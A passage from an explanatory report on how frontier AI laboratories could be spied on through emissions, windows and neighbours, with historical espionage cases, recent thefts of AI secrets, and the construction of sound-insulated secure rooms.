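20 log₁₀(*d*₂ / *d*₁) decibels.

When a listener moves from 10 to 300 metres away, the signal drops by 20 log₁₀ 30, or about 30 dB. The field is then 30 times weaker, and its power 900 times smaller. A larger antenna could make up the loss, but at 300 MHz it would have to be a dish roughly 12 metres across, which is hard to disguise.

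If the signal repeats, an eavesdropper can reduce the noise more cheaply by averaging. Kuhn needed to average 12 frames to read a laptop's screen from ten metres away, and the number of frames required grows with the square of the distance.

| Nearest listener | Typical position | Signal compared with 10 m | Time to read Kuhn's still page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Floor above or below | 10 dB stronger | One frame |
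| 10 m | A few offices away | – | 0.16 seconds |
| 30 m | Across a street | 10 dB weaker | 1.4 seconds |
| 100 m | Edge of a suburban campus | 20 dB weaker | 16 seconds |
| 300 m | Fence of a remote site | 30 dB weaker | 2.4 minutes |

Only the ten-metre time was measured. The others assume open air beyond the first ten metres, perfect alignment of the frames and no interference from other screens, so the real times would be longer, and at 300 metres the method might well fail. Still, the calculation suggests that distance protects a page left open over lunch less than it protects a spoken sentence or a password, because the listener can average many frames of the page but has no repeats of the sentence or password to average.

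An extra metre of distance weakens a signal most when the nearest stranger is close. Moving that stranger from 3 metres away to 30 weakens the signal by 20 dB, as much as moving them from 30 metres to 300. A laboratory that occupies a whole building gets the first of these reductions without leaving the city.

### What a city puts within reach

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind in London. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, and Moonshot, in Beijing, are also based in large cities. Google and Meta have large low-rise campuses in the suburbs south of San Francisco, but much frontier research takes place in ordinary urban offices with neighbours.

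An attacker on the other side of a shared wall or floor has the best position. They have a locked door, mains electricity and a plausible reason to be there every day, and they can wait a year for the right meeting. They are also close enough for short-range methods to become relevant, such as picking up the radio noise of a laptop's microphone through the wall. In many cities anyone can rent a serviced office by the month or a hotel room by the night, and the rent would be a small part of the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation.

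Buildings also carry signals further than open air would. A pipe, duct or cable that passes close to a machine can pick up its radio noise and conduct it to another floor, and the formula for how signals weaken with distance doesn't apply along the metal. In an old case, the CIA read plain text 400 metres down a signal line. Ventilation ducts also carry speech between floors. In a shared building, cables usually run through a common vertical shaft, called a riser, and the landlord's contractors have keys to it.

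Visitors and cleaners can bring a sensor right up to the equipment. The magnetic probe that read digits from an iPhone had to be less than a centimetre away, so it would not work from the street, but someone tidying the desk could easily get it close enough. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's suggestion that a spy could bribe the cleaning crew to plug devices into laptops. The owner of a remote site can hire and vet its cleaners, whereas in a shared tower the landlord often chooses the cleaning firm.

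Vehicles are less of a problem than neighbours because they are further away and have to leave eventually. But a city gives them cover, as van Eck's team found when it used a conspicuous van in London. The same van on the only road to an isolated laboratory would attract a guard within minutes.

### An embassy beside a telephone exchange

Embassies are the hardest neighbours to deal with. Under Article 22 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country's police may enter an embassy only with the consent of the head of the mission. If the host government suspects that someone inside is eavesdropping on a nearby office, it can protest or expel diplomats, but it can't go in and remove the equipment without that consent.

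China's plan for a new embassy in London shows how a government weighs this kind of proximity. In 2018 China bought Royal Mint Court, beside the Tower of London, where it intends to build an embassy with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space. The Wapping Telephone Exchange stands between two of the site's buildings but outside its boundary. Objectors feared for the sensitive cables that run near or under the site. New Vision's *UK court dismisses challenge against new Chinese embassy in London* (2026), an AFP report, adds that the *Daily Telegraph* had obtained unredacted plans that reportedly showed a "concealed chamber" near the cables.

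The British government granted planning permission on 20 January 2026. In its decision letter, the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government (2026) held that a planning decision can take account of security concerns tied to the particular site, but not general concerns about China as an occupant. The ministry accepted that the cables were a site-specific concern.

The ministry then decided that the cables were no reason to refuse. No one had suggested that the construction work or lawful use of the embassy would interfere with them. Neither the cables' owner nor any body responsible for national security had objected on that ground, and the ministry gave significant weight to the security bodies' lack of objection. It said the Foreign Secretary had powers under diplomatic law to deal with unlawful activity. Those powers offer an eavesdropper's neighbour little protection, because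 they apply only once someone has noticed the eavesdropping, and a passive receiver transmits nothing that would reveal it.

The heads of GCHQ and MI5, Keast-Butler and McCallum (2026), told ministers in *China Embassy at Royal Mint Court* that no one could realistically expect to eliminate every risk from a foreign embassy. They considered the package of protective measures, including those for cabling, acceptable, and saw an advantage in watching one Chinese site instead of the existing seven. The government therefore allowed the embassy and chose to protect the cables nearby. The security minister told Parliament that the government had acted to make them more resilient, in a statement that the High Court (2026) later quoted in a ruling on costs.

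In its *Press Notice* (2026), Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee agreed with the government's decision, concluding that the concerns "can be satisfactorily mitigated". But it complained that officials had prepared advice without some of the key facts and that important reports lacked detail. The evidence on the mitigation measures is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work.

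Local residents challenged the permission in court and lost on 31 July 2026. The summary of the High Court's *Royal Mint Court Residents’ Association v Secretary of State* (2026) explains that the judges examined whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. One of the residents' complaints was that the published plans did not describe the purpose of some rooms. The court held that the minister could decide how much description was necessary, so a neighbour may never learn what the rooms next door are for. On 6 August, the residents' solicitors, Leigh Day, announced in *Campaigners plan to take challenge against Chinese super-embassy to Court of Appeal* (2026) that the residents would ask for permission to appeal.

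Governments can decide quite precisely which parts of an embassy site have diplomatic protection. The original consent covered a paved public forecourt within the site, which emergency services would have needed the embassy's permission to enter. The Foreign Office later withdrew the forecourt from the consent for public safety reasons, so police can now enter it. The change also extended the area that the host country can inspect. A company has no such bargaining power. An AI laboratory that objected to a new embassy next door would probably need the security services to object as well, and it might have signed a ten-year lease before the embassy bought the site.

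### Looking through the window

Aschenbrenner's best-known remark on the subject, in Situational Awareness, is that someone who wants to steal a laboratory's secrets can "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows." The essay gives no example of anyone who did so, and the line is partly rhetorical, but reading secrets through a window is optically plausible.

The finest detail that a telescope can distinguish is about

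1.22 *λR* / *D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of light, *R* the distance and *D* the width of the telescope's lens or mirror. For green light and a 20-centimetre telescope at 100 metres, that is a third of a millimetre. Small letters on a screen are 2 or 3 millimetres high and need about half a millimetre of detail, so the telescope could in principle read them from about 150 metres. Handwriting on a whiteboard is more than ten times larger. The formula puts its range at over two kilometres, but in a city the warm air rising from roofs and streets would blur the picture well before that.

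A photograph is also more accurate than the other methods. Laser and radar recordings tend to lose consonants, and text recovered from a video cable is full of wrong characters, but a sharp picture of a whiteboard contains every subscript and number and takes a fraction of a second. The eavesdropper needs only a line of sight, which in a business district may come from dozens of windows in several buildings. Researchers who work with the blinds up are easiest to watch after dark, when the lit office is brighter than the street and the glass no longer reflects the sky.

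Turning a screen away from the window doesn't fully protect it, because shiny objects in the room reflect it. In 2008 Michael Backes, Markus Dürmuth and Dominique Unruh of Saarland University in Germany read text reflected in teapots, spectacles and other objects from ten metres away with equipment that cost less than $1,500, and from about 30 metres with a better telescope. The range is short because a curved surface shrinks the image. In a mug with a 4-centimetre radius, half a metre from the screen, the reflection is about 26 times smaller than the original, which cuts the 150-metre range for a direct view to about six metres. A small telescope therefore couldn't read a reflected page across most streets, but a large one might.

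Lip reading needs less detail than reading a screen, since a mouth is about five centimetres wide, but many sounds look alike. The lips close the same way for p, b and m, so an eavesdropper trying to learn a model's size would find it nearly impossible to tell "million" from "billion" by sight. People also turn their heads and cover their mouths. Software already reads lips better than trained people do on clear videos of a speaker facing the camera, but a meeting seen from across the street is much harder. Lip reading may be more useful in combination with a poor sound recording, because the lips show some of the consonants that are lost when sound is recovered from a window's vibrations.

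Drones extend all of this to upper floors that no other building overlooks. A small drone is noisy, shakes the camera and has to land after about half an hour, so it is better suited to quickly photographing a whiteboard than to long surveillance. In the United States and Britain, a private company generally may not jam a drone or shoot it down, even over the company's own land. A remote site is therefore exposed to drones too, but its guards have a better chance of noticing one.

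Looking through a window is the cheapest way to spy on an office from outside, and it gives the clearest copy of the information. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a closed blind blocks the view completely.

### The case for leaving the city

Gladstone AI made the most direct argument for moving in its April 2025 report, which it based on more than 100 interviews. The premise of the report's short chapter on emissions security is that a five-minute conversation can give away a technical secret worth billions of dollars. Gladstone AI says that spies can "easily" overhear sensitive conversations with parabolic microphones, laser microphones and piezoelectric sensors, which turn vibration into an electrical signal. It considers offices in dense urban areas especially exposed because an adversary can hide an operation in the noise of the city and disguise it as ordinary business.

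A government-backed project to build superintelligence would have to move its research, including algorithm development, to places it could secure. The former special-operations and intelligence staff Gladstone interviewed said the simplest approach is to build on undeveloped land far from any city.

The point about disguise is sound, and disguise is probably what people with operational experience know best. The word "easily" is harder to accept. The chapter gives no range, error rate or example, and the published experiments with lasers and radar recovered ordinary speech poorly even under favourable conditions. Secret equipment may be much better. But most of the interviewees are anonymous, and Gladstone doesn't say how many of them recommended a remote site or whether any disagreed. Such interviews are good evidence of what some professionals worry about, but they don't reliably show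 how often it happens.

The recommendation is also for a national project with government money and powers. Gladstone acknowledges that some researchers would refuse to leave downtown San Francisco for a remote place under close surveillance, but suspects that many of the best would come anyway because they regard the work as a calling. That is a guess, and a private laboratory that relied on it would be competing for researchers with companies that could offer the same work in San Francisco.

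### What the city hides from the listener

Noise hinders eavesdroppers too. On a busy street, an ordinary voice is about 20 dB below the traffic noise at ten metres. On a quiet night in the country, the background may be only 30 dB, so the voice is not 20 dB below it until about 300 metres, where it has fallen to about 10 dB. For two people talking outside, the quiet of the countryside can therefore cancel all the protection they gain from distance, although a person with a microphone is far easier to spot in an empty field.

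The balance is different for radio. Man-made radio noise is typically about 10 dB stronger in a city than in ordinary countryside, so a remote site has 10 dB less noise to mask its emissions. The extra distance in the earlier example weakens the emissions by 30 dB, which gives the remote site a net advantage of 20 dB. A clear zone of only about 30 metres would offset the weaker masking. Noise from nearby electronics seems to give little protection anyway, since Kuhn read the laptop's screen in a building full of other computers.

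Street noise protects conversations only from listeners who are exposed to it. It drowns out voices for someone on the pavement, and it shakes the windows, which hinders laser eavesdropping. A neighbour in a quiet room with a sensor on the shared wall hears very little of it. Traffic also dies down at night, when some researchers are still talking. The thick glazing common in city offices blocks a good deal of sound, but a company can install the same glass anywhere.

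### What a remote site costs

A new rural site takes years to plan and build, and many methods lose their value within months, so the laboratory would have to protect its current work elsewhere in the meantime. Researchers would also lose casual contact with universities and other companies, which sometimes leaks secrets but also produces new ideas. Concentrating the work creates a target, too. Gladstone itself warns that an adversary could sabotage a secure facility to drive the research into a less secure one.

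Aschenbrenner argues that a country should accept slower research in exchange for security even where a single company wouldn't. If security slows American laboratories by 10%, they keep 90% of their progress as a lead, whereas a laboratory whose secrets all leak keeps no lead. That argument works for security as a whole, but moving prevents only some of the leaks. If the move slows research by a tenth, it is worthwhile only if eavesdropping would otherwise capture more than a tenth of the secrets that don't leak some other way. Nobody outside the intelligence services knows that share. The experts RAND consulted worried more about people than about emissions, which suggests that the share may be small.

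Insiders can still leak secrets from a guarded, isolated site. Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, stood on a remote plateau in New Mexico under military guard, but at least two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

Trading firms offer some evidence that offices in dense cities can be protected. Many of them work in the middle of New York, Chicago or London and keep their secrets, even though people in the industry told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage. But they mostly face rivals rather than foreign intelligence services, so their record is better evidence about OC3 attackers than about OC4.

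A laboratory doesn't have to move everyone. Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the details of a particular breakthrough, and a group that size fits on part of one floor. If its meeting room is 15 metres inside the laboratory's own space instead of one metre from a neighbour's wall, the radio signal reaching the neighbour is about 24 dB weaker, not counting the effect of the walls in between. That is most of the reduction that the move from 10 metres to 300 would give. If the room has no windows, nobody can see into it from across the street. The laboratory would also need to control the rooms directly above and below.

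## Have these methods been used, and have AI laboratories been targets?

Spies have read secrets from stray emissions, but the public evidence is mainly a leaked list, a memoir and an unexplained antenna. In the best-documented cases of eavesdropping, spies planted a device instead. In the best-known thefts of AI secrets, employees and hackers copied files or messages. Gladstone AI has published some of the most alarming warnings about emissions, but it names no laboratory that lost a secret that way.

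### The carved seal in Moscow

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a microphone inside.

The device had no power supply. According to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), Soviet operators aimed radio waves at it from a van parked outside. Voices in the room moved a thin diaphragm in a metal cavity, which changed the reflected waves, and the operators turned those changes into speech. When they switched off the transmitter, the device was almost impossible to detect.

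The Soviets needed access only once, and they got it by giving the ambassador a present that he chose to hang up. According to the usual account, a British radio operator in Moscow gave the first warning in 1951, after hearing American voices on a Soviet air force channel. NSA's *"The Thing" and I* credits the discovery of the bug to Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security officer, and Sam Janey, who managed personnel at the residence.

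The seal was a planted device, although its operators read it from outside by radio. *Injected and Leaked* describes an attack on headsets that uses much the same principle but doesn't require planting a device, because the headset is already in the room. In both cases the eavesdropper has to transmit, which is how the seal was discovered.

### Sixteen typewriters

The bugs in typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow came closer to reading emanations. In August 1983, NSA learned that an ally had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. In an operation called GUNMAN, NSA then replaced most of the American embassy's electronics and shipped about 11 tons of old equipment home for inspection. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) tells the story from NSA's side.

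On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. X-rays of the whole machine then showed circuits inside a metal bar that ran along the machine's length. NSA eventually found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the consulate in Leningrad.

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Metal arms steer the ball, and each character moves a different combination of them. The Soviets had replaced six arms in each machine with non-magnetic ones, each with a strong magnet in its tip. A sensor in the bar detected the magnets' movements, and the bug converted each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight keystrokes, it sent the codes in a very short radio burst to a listening post nearby.

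Four bits allow only 16 values, and a Selectric II has 44 character keys, so several characters must have shared each code. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, which don't move the ball. NSA's analysts used probability to work out the Soviets' likely method of recovering the text. Ordinary prose would have been much easier to recover than a list of numbers, as with the garbled pages from a video cable.

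This was still a planted device, since someone had to open the typewriter and change its parts. NSA estimated that a skilled technician could do the work in half an hour. Soviet intelligence most likely did it while Soviet customs had the machines, and the investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

The first bugged machine had left for Moscow in October 1976, so the operation ran for nearly eight years. American inspectors looked for bugs during that time, partly with equipment from the 1950s. The bursts were too short for their instruments to register, and the Soviets had chosen to transmit them in the same frequency band as local television. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off by remote control during an inspection.

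In 1978, inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney and never worked out what it was for. A technician X-rayed typewriters that year but checked only the motor and the parts connected to the power supply, which looked normal because the bugs then in place ran on batteries. Another clue was that the Soviets did not let their own staff type classified documents on electric typewriters.

Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish which offices had used the machines. The Soviets had bugged the machines that handled text before encryption, although many NSA specialists had expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment.

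### The cabinet room in Dili

The evidence for the third case is weaker. In 2004, Australia and East Timor were negotiating over oil and gas beneath the sea between them. Officers of ASIS, Australia's foreign intelligence service, allegedly planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet office in Dili, under cover of renovations for an aid programme. According to The Independent's *Lawyer acting for East Timor is raided by Australian agents*, they recorded ministers talking before and after each negotiating session and sent the transcripts home in a diplomatic bag.

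The operation came to light through Witness K, a former officer who had been on the bugging team. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Story of the Shameful Timor Prosecution* traces K's complaint to a consulting job that Alexander Downer, Australia's former foreign minister, took with Woodside Petroleum, the company developing the oil and gas. K complained to the official who oversees the intelligence services, and the story gradually reached the press.

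Australia has refused to comment on the allegation, but it prosecuted Witness K, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to reveal secret information and received a three-month suspended sentence. *Australian spy avoids jail in East Timor espionage scandal* (McGuirk, 2021) notes that the open part of the hearing included no evidence of a bugging operation. The government also prosecuted K's lawyer, Bernard Collaery, but a new attorney-general dropped that case in July 2022. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The unjust prosecution of Bernard Collaery* explains that a conviction would have required the government to admit the spying in court.

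The bugging probably took place, because a government has little reason to fight for years to keep an operation secret if it never happened. Very little information about the devices themselves is public.

### Reading emissions from outside

Public evidence of passive collection is harder to find. NSA's declassified history of TEMPEST describes what may have been an attempt in Japan in 1962. An American officer was inspecting the area around a small cipher centre, as the rule about controlling a 200-foot zone required, and noticed a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital across the street, with wires running through the wall. It had disappeared by the next day. One television aerial on the hospital's roof pointed at the cipher centre, while the others pointed towards Tokyo. The history doesn't establish who put the antennas there or whether they picked up anything useful.

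Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, claimed in his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987) that British intelligence read French messages from 1960 to 1963, while Britain was trying to join the Common Market. He wrote that it had tapped the French embassy's cable in London and found a faint copy of the plain text alongside the encrypted signal, because the cipher machine was leaking it into the line. The CIA had found the same weakness in the American mixer a decade earlier, so the story is technically credible. But it rests on the memoir, and Wright had a grievance against MI5 over his pension.

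The best evidence of more recent use is a 2010 NSA list that Edward Snowden leaked to journalists. It pairs foreign embassies and missions in the United States with code names for the methods the NSA used to collect information from them. One code name refers to passive collection of emanations with an antenna, another to sensors for magnetic emanations, and a third to an optical system for reading computer screens. The list suggests that these methods were in regular use, though it doesn't give their ranges or results.

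There is even less evidence that lasers have been used to eavesdrop. The story about Theremin is hard to confirm, and Argo-A Security's claims about its long-range device don't show that anyone has used it in an operation.

### Thefts from AI companies

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was carried out with copy and paste. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft Of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's leak-prevention software did not catch the uploads, which went on for about a year from May 2022. In December 2023 a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that Ding would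 appear to be at work while in China.

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* reports that the engineer stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. RAND's definition of algorithmic insight excludes chips, so only part of this material would qualify.

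A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

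Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison, fined $2,500 and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed the secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. The case shows how easily an employee could take secrets from Google, but not that a competitor gained from them.

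A theft from OpenAI resembled eavesdropping more closely. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal online forum where employees discussed their latest work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* first reported the theft in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, but did get what an eavesdropper would want, which is researchers explaining their work to one another. The discussions were in text, so the hacker did not have to make out unclear words or numbers.

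More recent allegations also involve ordinary access. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which here means training their own models on answers from its Claude models. Anthropic said they used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers through the same interface that customers use.

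### Has China penetrated every frontier laboratory?

Harris and Harris (2025) write in the Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project* that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They think other states have probably penetrated them too.

Gladstone's most serious evidence comes from people inside the laboratories, who said that states were regularly stealing model weights. The published version of the report gives no date, laboratory or model for any of these thefts. One researcher mentioned a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company's leaders know China has probably penetrated it, but admitted to guessing what they think. Gladstone also redacted a long passage in this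 part, which may contain stronger evidence.

The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are weaker evidence than they seem. One is Ding's theft, but the court has since found too little evidence that he intended to help the Chinese state. In another, a Chinese hacking group sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees, but OpenAI said that it had blocked them before they reached company inboxes. In a third, Chinese state hackers stole a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read cloud customers' data. This shows that they can breach a well-defended company, but the data did not belong to a frontier laboratory's research group.

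The claim that all frontier laboratories have been penetrated also requires high confidence about each one. Suppose there are five and their chances of being penetrated are independent. To be 90% sure that a state has penetrated all five, an analyst would have to be about 98% sure of each. If a state made ten separate attempts on a laboratory, each with a one-in-three chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%. A state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year could make that many attempts. The claim is therefore plausible as a forecast based on what states can do and how much they want these secrets, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

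It is also unclear what counts as penetration. A recruited accountant and a hacker with a copy of the training code would both qualify, though they pose very different threats. Even if the claim is true in its strongest sense, it would not be evidence that a state exploited emissions, since a state could have penetrated the laboratories using only employees and stolen passwords.

A competitor's rapid progress is weak evidence of theft, because published papers, new recruits, distillation or independent discovery could also explain it. An indictment or a laboratory's incident report that described a particular theft would be much better evidence. If a laboratory gave each team a slightly different false figure and one of them turned up in a competitor's work, the laboratory would know that it had a leak and roughly where. The Ding case suggests that tying a theft to a government is difficult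 even when the thief is in court and the files are in evidence.

### How long spying stays secret

A passive receiver leaves nothing in the room it monitors, so a laboratory's failure to find signs of eavesdropping is only weak evidence that none has occurred. If it had occurred, the public probably wouldn't have heard about it yet.

| Operation | Began | Target found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
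| Great Seal | 1945 | 1952 | 1960 |
| Moscow typewriters | 1976 | 1984 | 1985 |
| Cabinet room in Dili | 2004 | by 2013 | 2013 |

The public learned of these operations after about 15, 8 and 9 years. Frontier AI laboratories became obvious targets only around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so four years without a public case would be normal even if someone had been listening throughout. Typical delays are probably longer than those in the table, which can't include operations that nobody has exposed.

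Still, the absence of public reports is weak evidence against one careful operation and stronger evidence against a large campaign. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that a state has read emissions from an AI laboratory once, and thinks such an operation would have had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The absence of reports should lower that belief only to 49%. If the claim is that states have done this 20 times, the chance that all 20 operations stayed secret is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and the belief should fall from 50% to 26%. This calculation treats the 20 operations as independent, and the 5% is a guess.

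The lack of traces isn't evidence of skilled eavesdropping, though, because a laboratory that nobody has ever spied on would also show no traces.

Even passive eavesdropping leaves some trace, because it needs people, equipment and somewhere to put them. In Japan, the American officer spotted the concealed antenna. Witness K and Snowden each exposed operations that the targets might never have discovered. A government that spied on an American laboratory would also risk exposure by its own staff.

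### Cheaper ways in

The other common argument is that spies don't need lasers and antennas when easier methods work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants in RAND's study rated human methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level. The thefts from Google and OpenAI fit that view.

A 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, suggests that the simplest methods are easy to carry out. A tester posed as a temporary worker in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. In view of the staff, the tester walked around looking at desks, screens and printers, put papers marked confidential into a briefcase and photographed a screen with a phone. The tester obtained information in 91% of 157 trials, and in 68% of them no employee questioned or reported the tester. About half of the sensitive information came from screens.

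The study was paid for by 3M, which benefits from a high success rate because it sells filters that stop people reading a screen from the side. The design also favoured the tester. Managers had agreed to the visits, and the tester wore a valid badge, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. A trial counted as a success if the tester got anything, and only 27% of what they collected was sensitive. A frontier laboratory with guarded doors should do better than an average office, but even at half the reported success rate, an intruder who made three visits would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. In Walker and Saxena's laser tests, by comparison, listeners recovered almost none of a live voice at normal loudness.

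This is a good reason to think that most theft from AI laboratories has not involved emissions. It is a weaker reason to expect this to continue, because which method is easiest depends on the defences. Soviet intelligence went to the trouble of building magnetic sensors into typewriters at an embassy where every employee knew the KGB was watching and the cipher machines were under guard. A laboratory that vets its staff, locks down its laptops and escorts its visitors leaves a determined spy with fewer alternatives to listening from next door.

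## How is a room built so that sound, sight lines and radio waves give nothing away?

A room that leaks very little has heavy, airtight walls, no view in from outside and an unbroken metal lining. The US government's usual standard of sound insulation stops people next door from following a conversation, but it isn't meant to stop a listener with instruments. A complete metal enclosure can weaken radio signals by 100 dB, far more than the foil-lined walls of many secure rooms do.

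Take a meeting room in a city tower, six metres by four and 2.7 metres high. One short wall separates it from another company's office, and the opposite wall has a window onto the street. A door in a long wall opens onto the laboratory's own corridor.

### Mass, air and sealant

Sound gets through a wall by shaking it, which turns the far side into a weak loudspeaker. A heavy wall moves less. For a single solid panel, the loss in decibels is roughly

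20 log₁₀(*fm*) − 47,

where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *m* is the mass of a square metre in kilograms. A sheet of plasterboard 16 mm thick weighs about 11 kilograms per square metre, so it blocks about 28 dB at 500 Hz. Doubling the mass adds only 6 dB. A solid panel would need to weigh about 80 kilograms per square metre to block 45 dB.

Two lighter panels with air between them can do the same job. The air acts as a soft spring, so the first panel passes little of its movement to the second. This works only at frequencies well above the one at which the panels bounce against the trapped air. For one sheet of plasterboard facing a double sheet nine centimetres away, that frequency is about 75 Hz, which is below nearly all the sound that makes speech understandable. Loose fibrous insulation in the gap absorbs some of the remaining sound, but packing it too tightly can let more sound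 through.

The usual rating for a wall, door or window is its sound transmission class (STC). A laboratory measures the sound loss in 16 frequency bands from 125 to 4,000 Hz, then raises a standard curve until the results fall below it by 32 dB in total or by 8 dB in any one band. The rating is the curve's value at 500 Hz.

The best-known public standard for secure rooms covers the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the US government accredits for its most restricted intelligence. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) set out how to meet Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs SCIFs. They require a sound transmission class (STC) of at least 45, at which normal speech is unintelligible outside the room and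 loud speech is faintly audible. Rooms with loudspeakers, such as those for video conferences, need STC 50, at which loud singing or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside.

For STC 45, the specifications suggest a wall with two sheets of plasterboard on the inside, one on the outside and insulation between. A wall usually blocks less sound in a building than in the laboratory, because sound also travels around it through the floor, ceiling and adjoining walls. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the Department of Defense's criteria for building such rooms, therefore calls for components with a laboratory rating 5 dB above the requirement. The finished room can pass if the measured sound level differs by 40 dB between the two sides where STC 45 is required, or by 45 dB where STC 50 is required.

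Suppose the shared wall in the example room actually blocks 50 dB, and ventilation and computers make 35 dB of background noise in the neighbour's office.

| Source in the meeting room | Level inside | Level next door | Compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | 60 dB | 10 dB | 25 dB quieter |
| Raised voice | 70 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB quieter |
| Loudspeaker during a video call | 80 dB | 30 dB | 5 dB quieter |

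Most people can follow sentences when speech and steady noise are about equally loud, but understand almost nothing when the speech is 10 dB quieter. The neighbour therefore can't follow the two conversations, but might catch parts of the video call. Through an STC 45 wall, the call would be as loud as the noise, so rooms with loudspeakers need the higher rating.

The calculation is less reassuring if the neighbour is a spy, who can switch off the computers and wait until the ventilation stops at night. If the background falls to 20 dB, a raised voice is as loud as the noise and a normal one only 10 dB quieter. Combining recordings from several sensors on the wall could gain perhaps another 10 dB. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says its acoustic rules are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception of audio emanations."

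### Doors, ducts and pipes

A small weak spot can let through more sound than the rest of a wall. Installers lift plasterboard into place on a spacer, which leaves a gap of 3 to 6 mm at the bottom. A 3 mm gap along the shared wall takes up about a thousandth of the wall's area. If nobody seals it, the gap lets through nearly all the sound power that reaches it, while the rest of the wall lets through one part in 100,000. About a hundred times as much sound therefore passes through the gap as through the rest of the wall, and the overall insulation falls from 50 dB to about 30 dB.

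Many office partitions also stop at the suspended ceiling, so speech passes over the top. A wall around a secure room has to run from the structural floor to the underside of the slab above, with flexible sealant along every edge. The floor and ceiling must block as much sound as the walls. Each recess cut into the plasterboard for a socket or pipe weakens the wall's sound insulation. Builders can mount wiring on the surface or run it inside an additional thin wall in front of the secure one.

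Doors are harder to fix. If a two-square-metre door blocks 30 dB and the rest of the corridor wall blocks 50 dB, the whole wall blocks only about 39 dB. An acoustic door is heavier than an ordinary one and has seals on all four sides. Its hinges lift it as it opens and lower it onto the bottom seal as it closes. A vestibule with a second door helps more, since at least one door can stay shut while people come and go.

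A ventilation duct is an open tube that can carry sound between rooms. Builders can fit a silencer, in which the air passes between sound-absorbing surfaces, or a Z-shaped section that makes the sound strike an absorbent lining several times. Both obstruct the airflow, so the building may need stronger fans.

### Masking speech with noise

Adding noise outside the room is often cheaper than thickening its walls. If a raised voice and the background noise are both at 20 dB on the neighbour's side, a vibrating device on the wall might raise the noise to 35 dB, leaving the voice 15 dB below it. A solid wall alone would need more than five times the mass to achieve the same 15 dB.

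The specifications for SCIFs call for masking noise from loudspeakers or vibrating devices on or near the paths by which speech could escape, including doors, windows, shared walls and ducts. The installer raises the volume until they can't understand the conversation from outside. That test is adequate against accidental overhearing but too lenient against sensors, so a laboratory worried about deliberate eavesdropping should use instruments to measure how far the noise exceeds the speech. The noise should also point away from the people in the room, who would otherwise raise their voices over it.

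On a window, the same kind of device shakes the glass directly. A voice at 60 dB moves an ordinary pane by about 0.3 nanometres at 500 Hz. If the device moves the pane by 3 nanometres at the same frequencies, a laser aimed at the glass picks up the voice 20 dB below the noise. The shaking does little against a laser that passes through the window and reflects from an object inside, so the window also needs a covering.

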